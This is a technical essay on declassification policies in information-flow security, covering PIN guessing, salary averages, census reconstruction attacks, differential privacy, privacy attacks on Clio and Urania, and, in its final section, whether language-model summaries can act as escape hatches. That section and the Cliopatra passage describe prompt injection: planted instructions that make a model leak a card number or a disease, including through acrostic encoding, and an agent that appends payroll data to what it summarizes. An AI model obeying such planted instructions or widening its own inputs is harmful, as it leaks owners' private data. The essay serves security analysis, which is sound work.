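Neither Volpano's result nor relative secrecy protects a secret short enough to find by trying every possible value. At one guess per second, a script can try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in under three hours. Locking the account after three wrong guesses limits the attacker's chance of finding the PIN to 0.03%, but neither definition includes this limit, so it must be added separately. The login service must also keep the count of wrong guesses between runs, or the attacker could reset it by starting a new run.

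The right limit on guesses depends on how people choose their secrets. With $m$ guesses, an attacker succeeds with probability at most $m$ times Smith's vulnerability $V(X)$. For random four-digit PINs and three guesses, this is 0.03%. If one customer in twenty chose 1234, a single guess would succeed 5% of the time, and no reasonable lockout would prevent that. An attacker can also stay within the limit by spreading guesses over many accounts. An attacker who makes three guesses on each of 10,000 accounts with random PINs finds three PINs on average.

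The number of guesses an attacker gets can change which of two programs is more dangerous. Smith compares the program that publishes the whole secret one time in eight with a program that always publishes all but the last three bits. Their min-entropy leakage is almost the same. An attacker with eight guesses can always recover the secret from the second program by trying every value of the three hidden bits. If one wrong guess raises an alarm, the first program may be worse, because the attacker can tell when it has published the secret and guess only then.

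A limit on login attempts works only if every guess has to go through the login service. Under Sabelfeld and Myers's policy, the salt and the stored hash may both be public, so an attacker can copy them and test all 10,000 PINs on another machine, where no lockout applies.

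## How do they treat averages and other aggregate statistics?

An average combines many people's secrets into a single number. Both definitions can permit a program to publish that number and nothing else about the underlying figures, but neither limits how much the number reveals about any one person.

### The average salary

Sabelfeld and Myers store the secret salaries of `n` employees in the variables `h1` to `hn` and publish the average in a low variable:

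```
avg := declassify((h1 + ... + hn)/n, low)
```

The program satisfies delimited release because it publishes exactly the value of its only escape hatch. The hatch puts all payrolls with the same total into one class. For example, salaries of 50, 60 and 70 thousand are in the same class as 70, 60 and 50 thousand, so the public can't tell if two people swap salaries. The public also can't tell if one person gets a raise of 5,000 and another gets an equal cut.

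The attack, which delimited non-disclosure fails to catch, makes the average equal to the first person's salary:

```
h2 := h1; ... hn := h1;
avg := declassify((h1 + ... + hn)/n, low)
```

To show that this violates delimited release, Sabelfeld and Myers choose two memories that differ only by a swap:

| | Memory 1 | Memory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `h1` at the start | 2 | 3 |
| `h2` at the start | 3 | 2 |
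| every other variable at the start | 0 | 0 |
| value of the hatch at the start | 5/n | 5/n |
| `avg` at the end | 2 | 3 |

Delimited release requires the final averages to agree because the hatch has the same value in both memories, but the averages differ. The type system also rejects the program, because it updates salaries that it later uses in a declassification.

Li and Zdancewic's system needs a global policy to release an average. For three employees, the policy lists the expression $(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3)/3$. The integrity labels stop the attack because every number in the attack's sum comes from $\sigma_1$. The checker also rejects a legitimate program that adds the salaries in a different order, unless someone adds a rule for reordering sums.

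### Two averages that reveal a salary

Suppose the company with salaries of 50, 60 and 70 thousand publishes the average over all three employees, 60 thousand, and the average over the first two, 55 thousand. Anyone can then work out that the three salaries add up to 180 thousand and the first two to 110 thousand, so the third person earns 70 thousand.

Neither average alone reveals the third salary. The first is consistent with every payroll that adds up to 180, so the third salary could be anything from 0 to 180. The second is consistent with every payroll whose first two salaries add up to 110, whatever the third is. Someone who sees both averages knows that the payroll meets both conditions, so the third salary must be 180 − 110 = 70.

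Askarov and Sabelfeld have a notation for this joint effect. For a set $E$ of released expressions, they write $m_1\; I(E)\; m_2$ if every expression in $E$ has the same value in the memories $m_1$ and $m_2$. If we treat this relation as a set of pairs of memories, two hatches together give the intersection of what each gives alone:

$$I(\{e_1, e_2\}) = I(\{e_1\}) \cap I(\{e_2\})$$

Here, any two memories that agree on both averages also agree on `h3`, the third salary. Delimited release would therefore allow a program containing both hatches to publish that salary directly with `l := h3`, though the type system would reject the program.

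The first two employees keep some protection, since swapping their salaries changes neither average. Releasing a third average, over the second and third employees, removes that protection. This average is 65, so the second employee earns 60 and the first earns 50. In general, each average is a linear equation in the salaries, and `n` independent equations determine `n` salaries.

A reviewer can find this problem if all the hatches are in one program. But suppose one program publishes the average in January, the third employee leaves, and another program publishes the new average in February. Each program satisfies delimited release on its own, but anyone who kept the January figure can do the subtraction.

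A colleague who already knows every salary but one can work out the last from a single average. If the first two employees tell each other what they earn, they can calculate the third salary from the company-wide average. Their own salaries are low data to them, and two memories that agree on `h1`, `h2` and the average also agree on `h3`. The escape hatch therefore permits the release of `h3` to these observers.

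An exact average doesn't protect salaries any better in a larger company. In a company of 1,000, someone who knows 999 salaries can still calculate the last one. Rounding the average to the nearest dollar would give little protection, because it would still narrow the last salary to a range of about 1,000 dollars.

### Reconstructing people from tables

Statistical offices face the same problem on a much larger scale. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) models a database as a list of $n$ bits, one for each person, which might record whether that person has an illness. An attacker may choose any group of people and ask how many of their bits are 1.

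Small errors in the answers give little protection. Suppose the attacker gets an answer for every possible group, and each answer is wrong by at most $E$. The attacker then looks for any list of bits whose counts all lie within $E$ of the published answers. At least one such list exists, because the true list qualifies.

The attacker's list may give a 1 to some people whose true bit is 0. The attacker's count for this group is the size of the group, and the true count is 0. Both are within $E$ of the same published answer, so the group has at most $2E$ members. The same argument applies to people listed as 0 whose true bit is 1, so the list is wrong about at most $4E$ people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

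Asking about every group is impossible in practice, since 1,000 people form $2^{1000}$ groups. Dinur and Nissim's main result is an algorithm that reconstructs most of the database in polynomial time from noisy answers. Preventing this requires errors of the order of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 32 for 1,000 people.

The US Census Bureau tested the danger on its own publications. The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics, or over 480 for each person it counted. Before making the tables, the Bureau swapped the locations of some households to protect their residents' privacy. It considered individual records too sensitive to publish except as a 10% sample with further protections, but it published tables for single census blocks, some with only one resident.

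*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) takes 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and looks for individual records that fit them all. Each record gives a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. When ages are grouped into 38 bands, an attacker can verify from the published tables alone that every record is correct for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people.

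These were the records after swapping, so the researchers also tested whether they exposed real people's answers. They focused on 3.4 million people in the perfectly reconstructed blocks who were unique and whose race and ethnicity differed from their block's most common combination. An attacker could infer these people's actual answers with 95% accuracy.

Critics dispute what such experiments prove. The Bureau's researchers had earlier reported that an attacker could reidentify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, each attaching different identities to the records. The figure of 97 million avoids this objection for part of the country, because it covers only blocks where the attacker can check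 the result.

Others, including Ruggles and Van Riper in 2022, argued that the method does no better than guessing. That is a fair concern on a block where nearly everyone has the same race and ethnicity, but it is less convincing for the 3.4 million people, since guessing their block's most common answer would be wrong for all of them.

Delimited release would have accepted a program that computed the 2010 tables and declared each one as an escape hatch, because the program would have published only what its policy listed. The reconstruction would have worked just as well on those tables.

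### Noise and a privacy budget

According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, Dinur and Nissim's discovery led directly to differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what the public sees. The Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census.

In the form used by Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a randomized program $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

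$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible outputs and every two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one record. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much the record can change the probability of any result. The other number, $\delta$, allows a small exception and is often close to 0.

A program can meet this condition for a count by adding random noise $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon |k|}$. Suppose the count is 10 without Alice and 11 with her, and the program publishes 12. This requires noise of 2 without Alice and noise of 1 with her, and noise of 1 is $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the published figure is only about 1.1 times as likely with Alice as without her.

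Salary totals need more noise because one person can change the total by more than 1. If no salary exceeds 200,000 dollars and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise in the total is typically around 200,000 dollars. This changes the average by about 20 dollars in a company of 10,000 employees, but by about 67,000 dollars in a company of three, where it makes the average useless.

The bound holds whatever the attacker already knows. The colleague who knows 9,999 of the 10,000 salaries can subtract them from the noisy total, but gets only the last salary plus noise about as large as the highest possible salary.

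Liu and colleagues list two further properties that make the definition practical. First, the $\varepsilon$ values of separate releases add up, so ten statistics released at 0.1 each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of at most 1. A publisher can therefore set a total budget and stop when it runs out. Some runtimes for language-model agents also keep disclosure budgets. Second, nobody can weaken the guarantee by doing further computation on the published results.

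Setting both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0 gives a version of noninterference. Changing one record then can't affect the probabilities of the outputs, and since a series of such changes can turn any dataset into any other, the outputs can't depend on the data at all.

For positive $\varepsilon$, differential privacy and delimited release protect against different things. Unlike delimited release, differential privacy bounds what a release reveals about one person, even in combination with other releases. But it lets a program reveal any fact about the group. A differentially private program may publish a company's average salary to within 20 dollars, even if the company regards that average as a trade secret. Delimited release forbids this unless the policy declares the average.

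Delimited release also works for a single person's secret that isn't combined with other people's data. If a login page had to behave almost the same for any two stored passwords, as differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ would require, it would accept wrong guesses almost as often as right ones. With an escape hatch, the page can give an exact answer to the one permitted question, whether the guess matches the stored password.

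A programmer can combine the two by putting the noise inside the hatch. If `r` is a secret random number, the hatch `(h1 + ... + hn + r)/n` stops the program from publishing `r` or a salary separately. It cannot show whether `r` is random enough, because a partition records only which payrolls remain possible, and with the right noise any payroll can produce any published figure. By that standard, the noisy average reveals nothing about the salaries, even though it makes some payrolls more likely than others. $\varepsilon$ measures how much more likely.

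### Reports written by language models

Some aggregate statistics are now written as prose. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to learn how people use its chatbot, Claude. A model summarizes each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries into clusters. Another model then writes a title and a short description for each cluster, such as a cluster of requests for help with a tabletop role-playing game.

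Clio has four layers of protection. It instructs its models to leave out private information, both when they summarize a conversation and when they describe a cluster. It then drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any finished descriptions that still contain private details. Tamkin and colleagues judged formal guarantees such as differential privacy difficult to apply to rich text, so they measured the results instead. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no cluster with private data.

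An escape hatch would not add much, because nobody can write down in advance which function of the conversations the model will compute. If a policy declared the whole pipeline as a hatch, delimited release would accept any text the pipeline produced, as it would for a model's summary of a single private document.

Tamkin and colleagues' audit did not include anyone trying to make the system leak. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried this on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 public chats and 100 invented medical chats, which they targeted one at a time. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease by planting conversations that resembled the target chat and contained instructions for the models that process them.

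A minimum cluster size is meant to hide each person among others. Here the attacker had written every other conversation in the cluster, much like the colleague who knows every salary but one.

The attack's success rate depended on the models inside Clio. In the worst case, the attacker could name the disease for 65% of targets and was almost always right. With Claude models, the share was 17%, and every answer was correct. In a larger test with 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share fell to 2%. Those answers were also all correct, while guesses from the symptoms alone were right about half the time.

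Across four families of models, 163 descriptions revealed a disease to the attacker, and the model that checks the descriptions flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them its best privacy rating, partly because they contained no names or addresses.

The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines wrote in *Research highlight* (2026) that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. Anthropic has since let three outside research groups use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each, and has published the resulting descriptions and counts (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, August 2026).

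Before the release, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to find privacy violations in the data. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know the study's question or dates in advance, and the conversations would have to get through random sampling and then automated and human review.

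Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design before it runs. The audit doesn't settle this, because the Imperial team worked only from finished data and could not plant anything. But the Clio experiment used invented patients and far fewer chats than Claude receives, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against the real service.

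Even the plain counts in such a release can reveal more than the publisher intended. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system suppresses the third category because it is too small, but a reader can subtract to infer that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it leads to a fact about an identifiable person or group.

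### A report with a noise guarantee

Urania, which Liu and colleagues built at Google, adds differential privacy to a system like Clio. It adds noise when it chooses cluster centers and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only the most frequent keywords. Its text is therefore computed only from protected results, so the privacy guarantee holds whether or not the model follows its instructions.

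The total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of what the steps spend. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a Clio-like system without noise also appeared in Urania's reports. The totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list:

| Total $\varepsilon$ | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| no noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

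Less common subjects can get lost. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model that compared Urania's descriptions with those of the system without noise preferred Urania's more than 60% of the time. But it rated both below 1.4 out of 5 on average, so the preference means little.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether Urania's reports revealed that one sensitive conversation was among 100. Their detector scored 0.53 on Urania and 0.58 on the system without noise, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They acknowledge that a carefully designed attack might do better against either system.

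Annamalai and colleagues ran a stronger test by trying their attack on Urania. They counted how often the attacker was right when naming a disease. In that comparison, the attacker was always right against Clio. Against Urania with $\varepsilon = 25$, the attacker was right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, because the noise can put an unrelated disease in the description. With $\varepsilon = 50$, the attacker was right 58% to 100% of the time. Peter Kairouz, one of the three researchers, also worked on Urania.

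The mathematical guarantee at these settings is very weak. With $\varepsilon = 25$, it allows one conversation to make a result about 72 billion times as likely. The noise seems to protect against this attack better than the bound guarantees, but a different attack might come closer to the bound. Urania loses most topics at the settings where the bound is more meaningful.

*SHIP* (2026) presents a newer method and compares it with several differentially private alternatives, including Urania. Google has also applied Urania to people's requests for generated and edited images. The resulting paper, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), claims that the summaries will not contain personal data even if the keywords do. The theorem guarantees less than that, because it only limits how much one conversation can change the probability of a summary.

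The theorem's guarantee also applies per conversation rather than per person. Someone who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations contributes 20 records, so the bound on their combined influence is $20\varepsilon$, which is 100 even at Urania's strictest tested setting.

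## What can still go wrong when only the released content is specified?

Delimited release compares only the beginning and end of a run. Askarov and Sabelfeld show with a three-line program that it therefore allows a release to come too early:

```
l := h;
c;
l := declassify(h, low)
```

Here `c` is any code that doesn't change `h`, such as code that takes a customer's payment. The program copies the secret `h` into the public variable `l` before `c` runs, so anyone who can read `l` in the meantime gets the secret without paying. Delimited release accepts this program because `h` is an escape hatch, and runs that start from two memories that agree on `h` end with the same `l`.

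The program doesn't even have to reach the declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands give this example:

```
if true then l := h*h
        else l := declassify(h*h, low)
```

The `else` branch never runs, but the escape hatch inside it still permits the leak in the other branch, so a forgotten line of dead code can allow a release elsewhere in the program.

Sabelfeld and Myers's type system rejects both programs because it lets a secret reach a low variable only through a `declassify`. The gaps affect methods that check the definition directly, such as self-composition, which compares only the final values of `l` and would accept both programs.

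### Opening a hatch when the program reaches it

In 2007, Askarov and Sabelfeld proposed localized delimited release, which treats an escape hatch as open only after the program has executed it. Each run starts with an empty set $E$ of released expressions, and evaluating `declassify(e)` adds `e` to the set.

Take two starting memories, $i_1$ and $i_2$, that agree on the low variables. As with the salary averages, $i_1\; I(E)\; i_2$ means that they agree on every expression in $E$. The definition follows both runs and requires each step of one to have a counterpart in the other, which may consist of several steps or none. At every matching pair of points, the current memories $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the current sets $E_1$ and $E_2$ must satisfy two conditions:

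$$i_1\; I(E_1)\; i_2 \iff i_1\; I(E_2)\; i_2$$

$$i_1\; I(E_1)\; i_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; m_1 =_{low} m_2$$

The lower formula requires the public variables to agree for as long as the open hatches can't tell the starting memories apart. Here is the early release with `h` = 1 in one run and `h` = 2 in the other:

| Point in the program | `l` in run 1 | `l` in run 2 | Open hatches |
|---|---|---|---|
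| start | 0 | 0 | none |
| after `l := h` | 1 | 2 | none |
| after `l := declassify(h, low)` | 1 | 2 | `h` |

After `l := h`, no hatch is open, so the values of `l` in the two runs must agree. They don't, so the definition rejects the program. If the declassification came first, the hatch `h` would already distinguish the two memories, and `l` could differ. The definition also rejects the program with the unreachable `declassify`, because no hatch ever opens but `l` ends at 1 in one run and 4 in the other.

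The upper formula catches programs that leak through their choice of hatch:

```
h2 := 0;
if h1 then l := declassify(h1, low)
      else l := declassify(h2, low)
```

If `h1` is 0, which counts as false, the program opens only the hatch `h2`, but `l` is then 0, so an observer also learns that `h1` is 0. Delimited release accepts the program because both variables are hatches. The localized version rejects it. Suppose `h1` is 1 in one starting memory and 0 in the other, and `h2` is the same in both. The first run opens `h1`, which distinguishes the memories, but the second opens only `h2`, which does not.

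Menz and colleagues point out that delimited release can test its escape hatches once, at the start. But a policy about where a release happens needs a test each time the program writes something the attacker can see. Balliu and colleagues describe a similar condition in terms of an observer's knowledge. They give each releasable expression a flag that becomes true at its release point, and the observer may learn only what the flags set so far allow.

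Askarov and Sabelfeld prove that every program satisfying localized delimited release also satisfies delimited release. The reverse is false, even for programs without escape hatches. The program `l := h; l := 0` satisfies delimited release because `l` always ends at 0, but the localized version rejects it because the first assignment exposes `h`.

One might try to get the same protection from two separate checks, one for what a program releases and one for where. Mantel and Reinhard (2007), in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*, define separate conditions of this kind, which also work for programs with several threads. Askarov and Sabelfeld object with the case of a company that publishes its average salary now and will publish individual salaries only if it goes bankrupt. With two employees, their attack looks like this:

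```
t := h2;
h2 := h1;
l := declassify((h1 + h2)/2, low);
h2 := t;
...
l1 := declassify(h1, low);
l2 := declassify(h2, low)
```

The supposed average is the first employee's salary. A check on content alone allows this because the program is allowed to release that salary eventually, and a check on location alone allows it because the line contains a `declassify`. Localized delimited release rejects the program because only the escape hatch for the average is open when the supposed average appears. The earlier attack on the average salary fails for the same reason.

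### Late and repeated releases

Localized delimited release prevents a program from publishing a secret too early, but lets it wait as long as it likes after opening the hatch:

```
t := h;
h := 0;
l := declassify(h, low);
h := t;
l := h
```

The marked line publishes 0, and the program releases the real secret two lines later. Askarov and Sabelfeld deliberately allow this because they aim to stop releases before the declassification. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg note in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement* that such a delay may be hard to reconcile with a policy that requires, say, an accurate audit log.

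In their own system, public observers may learn something new about a secret only at a marked assignment, whose specification defines what it may reveal and under which conditions. In their main example, a clinic may send an insurer a patient's diagnosis but not the doctor's notes. The record must be the latest version and contain a firm diagnosis, both users must have logged in, and the program must already have written an entry in the audit log. A type checker checks most of the program, and a verifier proves that the conditions hold at the marked assignment.

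These specifications refer to a secret's current value, which would allow laundering, so Banerjee and colleagues forbid changing a secret before a declassification uses it. They admit that this rule is impractical for an electronic wallet, whose balance has to fall with every purchase, and suggest that policies refer to the balance at the start of each session.

Another choice is whether a program may repeat a release. Under localized delimited release, an open hatch never closes, so a program that has logged a card number and cleared the log may write the number there again. Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, argue that either answer can be right. An intelligence agency that has given the army a file may reasonably treat the release as permanent, while the owner of a credit card may expect that the program can't log the number again after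 clearing the log. Broberg et al. also found that published definitions differ on this point, often without their designers having consciously chosen.

Time-based policies can make a release wait for an event, such as confirmation that a customer has paid for a software key.

### When the attacker picks the digits

The shop that may log four digits of a card number per purchase has a different problem. Suppose `digits(card, i)` returns the four digits that begin at position `i`, and `i` is public:

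```
log := declassify(digits(card, i), low)
```

Every purchase satisfies both delimited release and localized delimited release, because the program publishes the value of its only hatch for the given `i`. If the attacker sets `i` to 1, 5, 9 and 13 in four purchases, the log contains all sixteen digits. If the digits are random, a trillion possibilities remain after the first purchase, 100 million after the second, 10,000 after the third and one after the fourth.

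The shop can fix this by declaring `digits(card, 13)`, the last four digits. A thousand purchases then reveal no more than one does. A login page can't use the same fix, because the visitor has to choose the guess.

*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) describes robust declassification as forbidding an untrusted attacker from influencing the timing or content of a release. Attackers can gain such influence by, for example, planting instructions in text that a language-model agent reads. Robust declassification still accepts the program `p := s`, which always publishes its secret and which *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) gives as an example.

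### Data with several owners

So far, one policy has covered all the secrets, but a web page may combine data from companies that don't trust each other. For example, two services might agree to swap a user's address books only if neither can take the other's without giving its own. Decentralized delimited release (Magazinius and colleagues, 2011) lets each owner declare its own hatches and allows a release only if all the owners agree.

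Suppose a program's memory holds two numbers, `x` and `y`. Owner $p$ wants to protect only `x`, and owner $q$ wants to protect both. Owner $p$ declares the hatch `x`, and $q$ declares the hatch `x + y`.

With both variables visible as far as $p$ is concerned, $p$ requires two memories to look alike only if they agree on `x` and `y`. Owner $q$ requires them to look alike whenever they have the same sum. The combined policy must respect both demands, so it takes the union of the two relations:

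$$\bigl(I(\{y\}) \cap I(\{x\})\bigr) \;\cup\; I(\{x + y\}) \;=\; I(\{x + y\})$$

The left part adds nothing because memories that agree on both numbers also agree on the sum. The program may therefore release only the sum. For example, it must treat `x` = 1, `y` = 4 the same as `x` = 2, `y` = 3, because owner $q$ would not let an observer tell them apart, even though $p$ would.

Extra hatches from one owner permit more releases because they remove pairs from that owner's relation, but an extra owner can only restrict what may be released. Suppose both owners protect both numbers, and one declares only `x` while the other declares only `y`. Any two memories that agree on either number must look alike. For example, the memory (`x`, `y`) = (1, 4) must look like (1, 3) because `x` is the same, and (1, 3) must look like (2, 3) because `y` is the same. Such chains connect every pair of memories,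 so the program is not allowed to release anything.

Escape hatches still refer to the starting values of variables, so laundering fails here too. The program `x := y; z := x + y`, with `z` public, sets `z` to 2 when `x` and `y` start at 1 and 1, and to 4 when they start at 0 and 2, although both pairs have the same sum.

Magazinius and colleagues enforce these policies with the run-time monitor described earlier. It matches hatches by their text, so it is stricter than the definition. In the example with $p$ and $q$, it would reject the sum because $p$ listed only `x`.

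### Four principles for checking a definition

With so many definitions of permitted release, it is useful to have tests for the definitions themselves. Sabelfeld and Sands propose four:

- **Semantic consistency:** replacing code that contains no declassification with equivalent code doesn't change whether the program is secure.
- **Conservativity:** for programs without declassification, security means noninterference.
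- **Monotonicity of release:** adding a declassification can't make a secure program insecure.
- **Non-occlusion:** a declassification can't hide an unrelated leak.

The verdicts on delimited release and relaxed noninterference below are Sabelfeld and Sands's, and those on the localized version are Askarov and Sabelfeld's:

| Principle | Delimited release | Relaxed noninterference | Localized delimited release |
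|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | yes | no | yes |
| Conservativity | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity of release | yes | yes | no |
| Non-occlusion | no | yes | yes |

Delimited release fails non-occlusion because it collects hatches from the whole program, including code that never runs.

Relaxed noninterference fails semantic consistency because its equivalence rules are narrow. For example, under a policy that permits `x mod 4`, a program that publishes `x mod 4` stops passing if someone rewrites the expression as `(x + 0) mod 4`.

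Localized delimited release fails monotonicity on a program that always sets `l` to 0:

```
t := 0;
if h then l := t
     else l := 0
```

Here `t` is a high variable. The program is secure, but changing `l := t` to `l := declassify(t, low)` makes it insecure under the definition. Suppose `h` is 1 and `t` is 0 in one starting memory, and `h` is 0 and `t` is 1 in the other. The first run opens the hatch `t`, whose value differs between the two starting memories, while the second run opens nothing. This counts as a leak under the definition because the hatch refers to the starting value of `t`, even though the program has replaced that value with 0 and releases only 0.

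Monotonicity also conflicts with another useful property. A definition is compositional if joining two secure programs always gives a secure program, so that reviewers can approve the parts separately. Mantel and Reinhard consider a policy that permits the release of `h1 + h2` and these two lines:

```
h1 := 0;
l := declassify(h1 + h2, low)
```

The first line alone reveals nothing and the second alone does only what the policy permits, but together they publish `h2`. A compositional definition therefore has to reject `h1 := 0` on its own. But that line is harmless when the policy has no hatches, so adding a hatch would make a secure program insecure, and the definition would not be monotonic. Mantel and Reinhard offer one compositional condition and one monotonic condition, and see no way to have both properties at once. Delimited release accepts each line separately but rejects the pair,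 so neither it nor its localized version is compositional.

The principles are only a sanity check. Sabelfeld and Sands demonstrate this with what they call naive release, which accepts a program if any two runs look the same or at least one of them executes a `declassify`. It accepts `x := declassify(0, low); l := h`, which declassifies a constant and then publishes the whole secret, yet it fares the same as delimited release on all four principles. Non-occlusion is also a matter of judgment. Mantel and Reinhard point out that proving a definition satisfies it would require an independent definition of a leak, which is what these definitions are supposed to supply.

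### Choosing the hatch

All these definitions take the declared hatches as given. Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" to their four dimensions of declassification, but concluded that the reason for a release depends on the application and belongs to the software's design stage.

An escape hatch that was sensible when it was declared can also become a bad choice later. Suppose a company declares `(h1 + ... + hn)/n` as the hatch to publish each department's average salary, when its smallest department has 40 people. After a reorganization, one department has a single employee, and the program publishes that person's salary. The program still satisfies both delimited release and localized delimited release, because it releases exactly the average that the company approved.

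## Can a summary written by a language model serve as an escape hatch?

An office assistant that runs on a language model might read a mailbox, open a few files and post a summary to a team chat. In such an assistant, called an agent, the model chooses the steps and the surrounding software carries them out. The assistant's owner may be happy for colleagues to see a summary of a private report, but not the report itself. The rule "only a summary may leave" seems to be a what-policy, and delimited release offers a way to check whether it is.

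The agent also reads text from people its owner has no reason to trust, such as incoming emails and web pages. A model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in an email as if the owner had written it. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection.

### Writing the policy as a hatch

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random number generator picks one. The generator's starting number, called the seed, determines all of its picks. For a given model, a summary therefore depends on the document, the prompt and the seed:

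```
out := declassify(summary(doc, prompt, seed), low)
```

Here `doc` is high, `prompt` is low, and `out` is the outbound message, the text that the agent sends beyond its trusted boundary.

If the owner fixes the prompt and the seed in advance, the hatch is an ordinary function of the document. The program then satisfies delimited release because it publishes only the value of its one hatch. Two documents are in the same class if the model would summarize them in the same words.

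This partition is well defined, but nobody can say what it is. A reviewer knows without running anything that `parity(h)` gives the same result for 6 and 8. With a summary, the reviewer might want to know whether two medical letters that differ only in the diagnosis always get the same summary. If the model gives one such pair matching summaries, another pair may still get different ones, and there are far too many pairs to try.

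An attacker may have an easier job. Suppose they know the prompt, the seed and everything in the letter except the diagnosis, and can run the same model. They can insert each of 50 possible diagnoses and see which versions of the letter produce the published summary, much as they would test PINs against a stolen hash. This works even if the summary doesn't mention the diagnosis, as long as changing the diagnosis changes a word somewhere else in the summary.

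### Other people's requests as a hidden input

The same prompt and seed may still produce different text. Servers usually process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round intermediate results, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference may change which one the model outputs.

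Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's output when it ran on 32 requests at once and on one at a time. They switched off the randomness, so the model always used the most probable token. That token differed between the two settings at 62 of 32,640 steps. Such changes are rare, but a single one can change the rest of the text. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two settings, and extra training reduced this to 38.1%. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs from OpenAI's commercial service occasionally differ, even with fixed seeds.

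The server's other work is therefore another input to the escape hatch. A monitor that recomputed the summary and compared it with the outgoing text would sometimes block a legitimate message. Operators can avoid this by using more precise arithmetic or software that always adds numbers in the same order, but either option roughly doubles the computing resources needed.

### A distribution for every document

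If the agent uses a fresh, secret seed each time, a document has a probability distribution over possible summaries instead of a single summary. One could declare this distribution as the hatch, and put two documents in the same class if the model gives each possible summary the same probability for both. Sabelfeld and Sands had already shown that the partition model extends to probabilistic systems.

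By this standard, the hatch separates nearly every document from all others. If the model starts its summary with "The" with probability 0.4120 for one report and 0.4121 for another, the hatch separates the two reports. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different inputs almost surely produce different internal vectors at the last token, for standard models under mild assumptions. The model computes the next token's probabilities from this vector. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two inputs with the same vector. Their theorem covers the vectors, not the probabilities or the finished summaries, so it supports but doesn't prove the claim that nearly every document produces a different distribution over summaries.

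A hatch that has a different value for every document permits the release of the document itself, by the same one-to-one argument as for password hashes. A program that published the whole report would therefore comply with the policy. But someone who sees a single summary learns much less. To tell a first-word probability of 0.4120 from one of 0.4121 using only the first word of each summary, they would need about 100 million summaries of the same report.

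### Whoever writes the prompt picks the function

Now suppose that a stranger's email reaches the model together with the owner's instructions:

```
out := declassify(summary(doc, prompt || mail, seed), low)
```

If the email is harmless, the model summarizes the report. If the email contains an instruction to reply with the card number in the report, the same expression may copy out the number. A subtler instruction could be to write an ordinary summary whose sentences begin with letters that spell the number. Delimited release accepts the program in every case, because the program publishes the value of its hatch for the email it started with.

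The shop that logged four digits of a card number had the same weakness, but its attacker could choose only which digits to log. Here the attacker can choose any function they can get the model to compute.

Real agents usually receive the email after they have started running. The starting value of `mail` then contains no information about the email's contents, so the definition rejects honest summaries along with the attack. Evaluating the hatch after the email arrives, as Lux and Mantel did for salaries, makes the honest program acceptable again, but also readmits the attack.

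Keeping emails away from the part of the agent that makes decisions gives only partial protection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes an agent design called Fides, which can have an isolated model summarize the emails so that they can't influence who receives the summary. The emails can still influence what the summary contains, for example if one includes an instruction to leave it empty. The planted conversations that Annamalai and colleagues used against Clio exploited the same weakness.

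An agent can also defeat the policy without an attacker's email, by editing the input first:

```
doc := doc || payroll;
out := declassify(summary(doc, prompt, seed), low)
```

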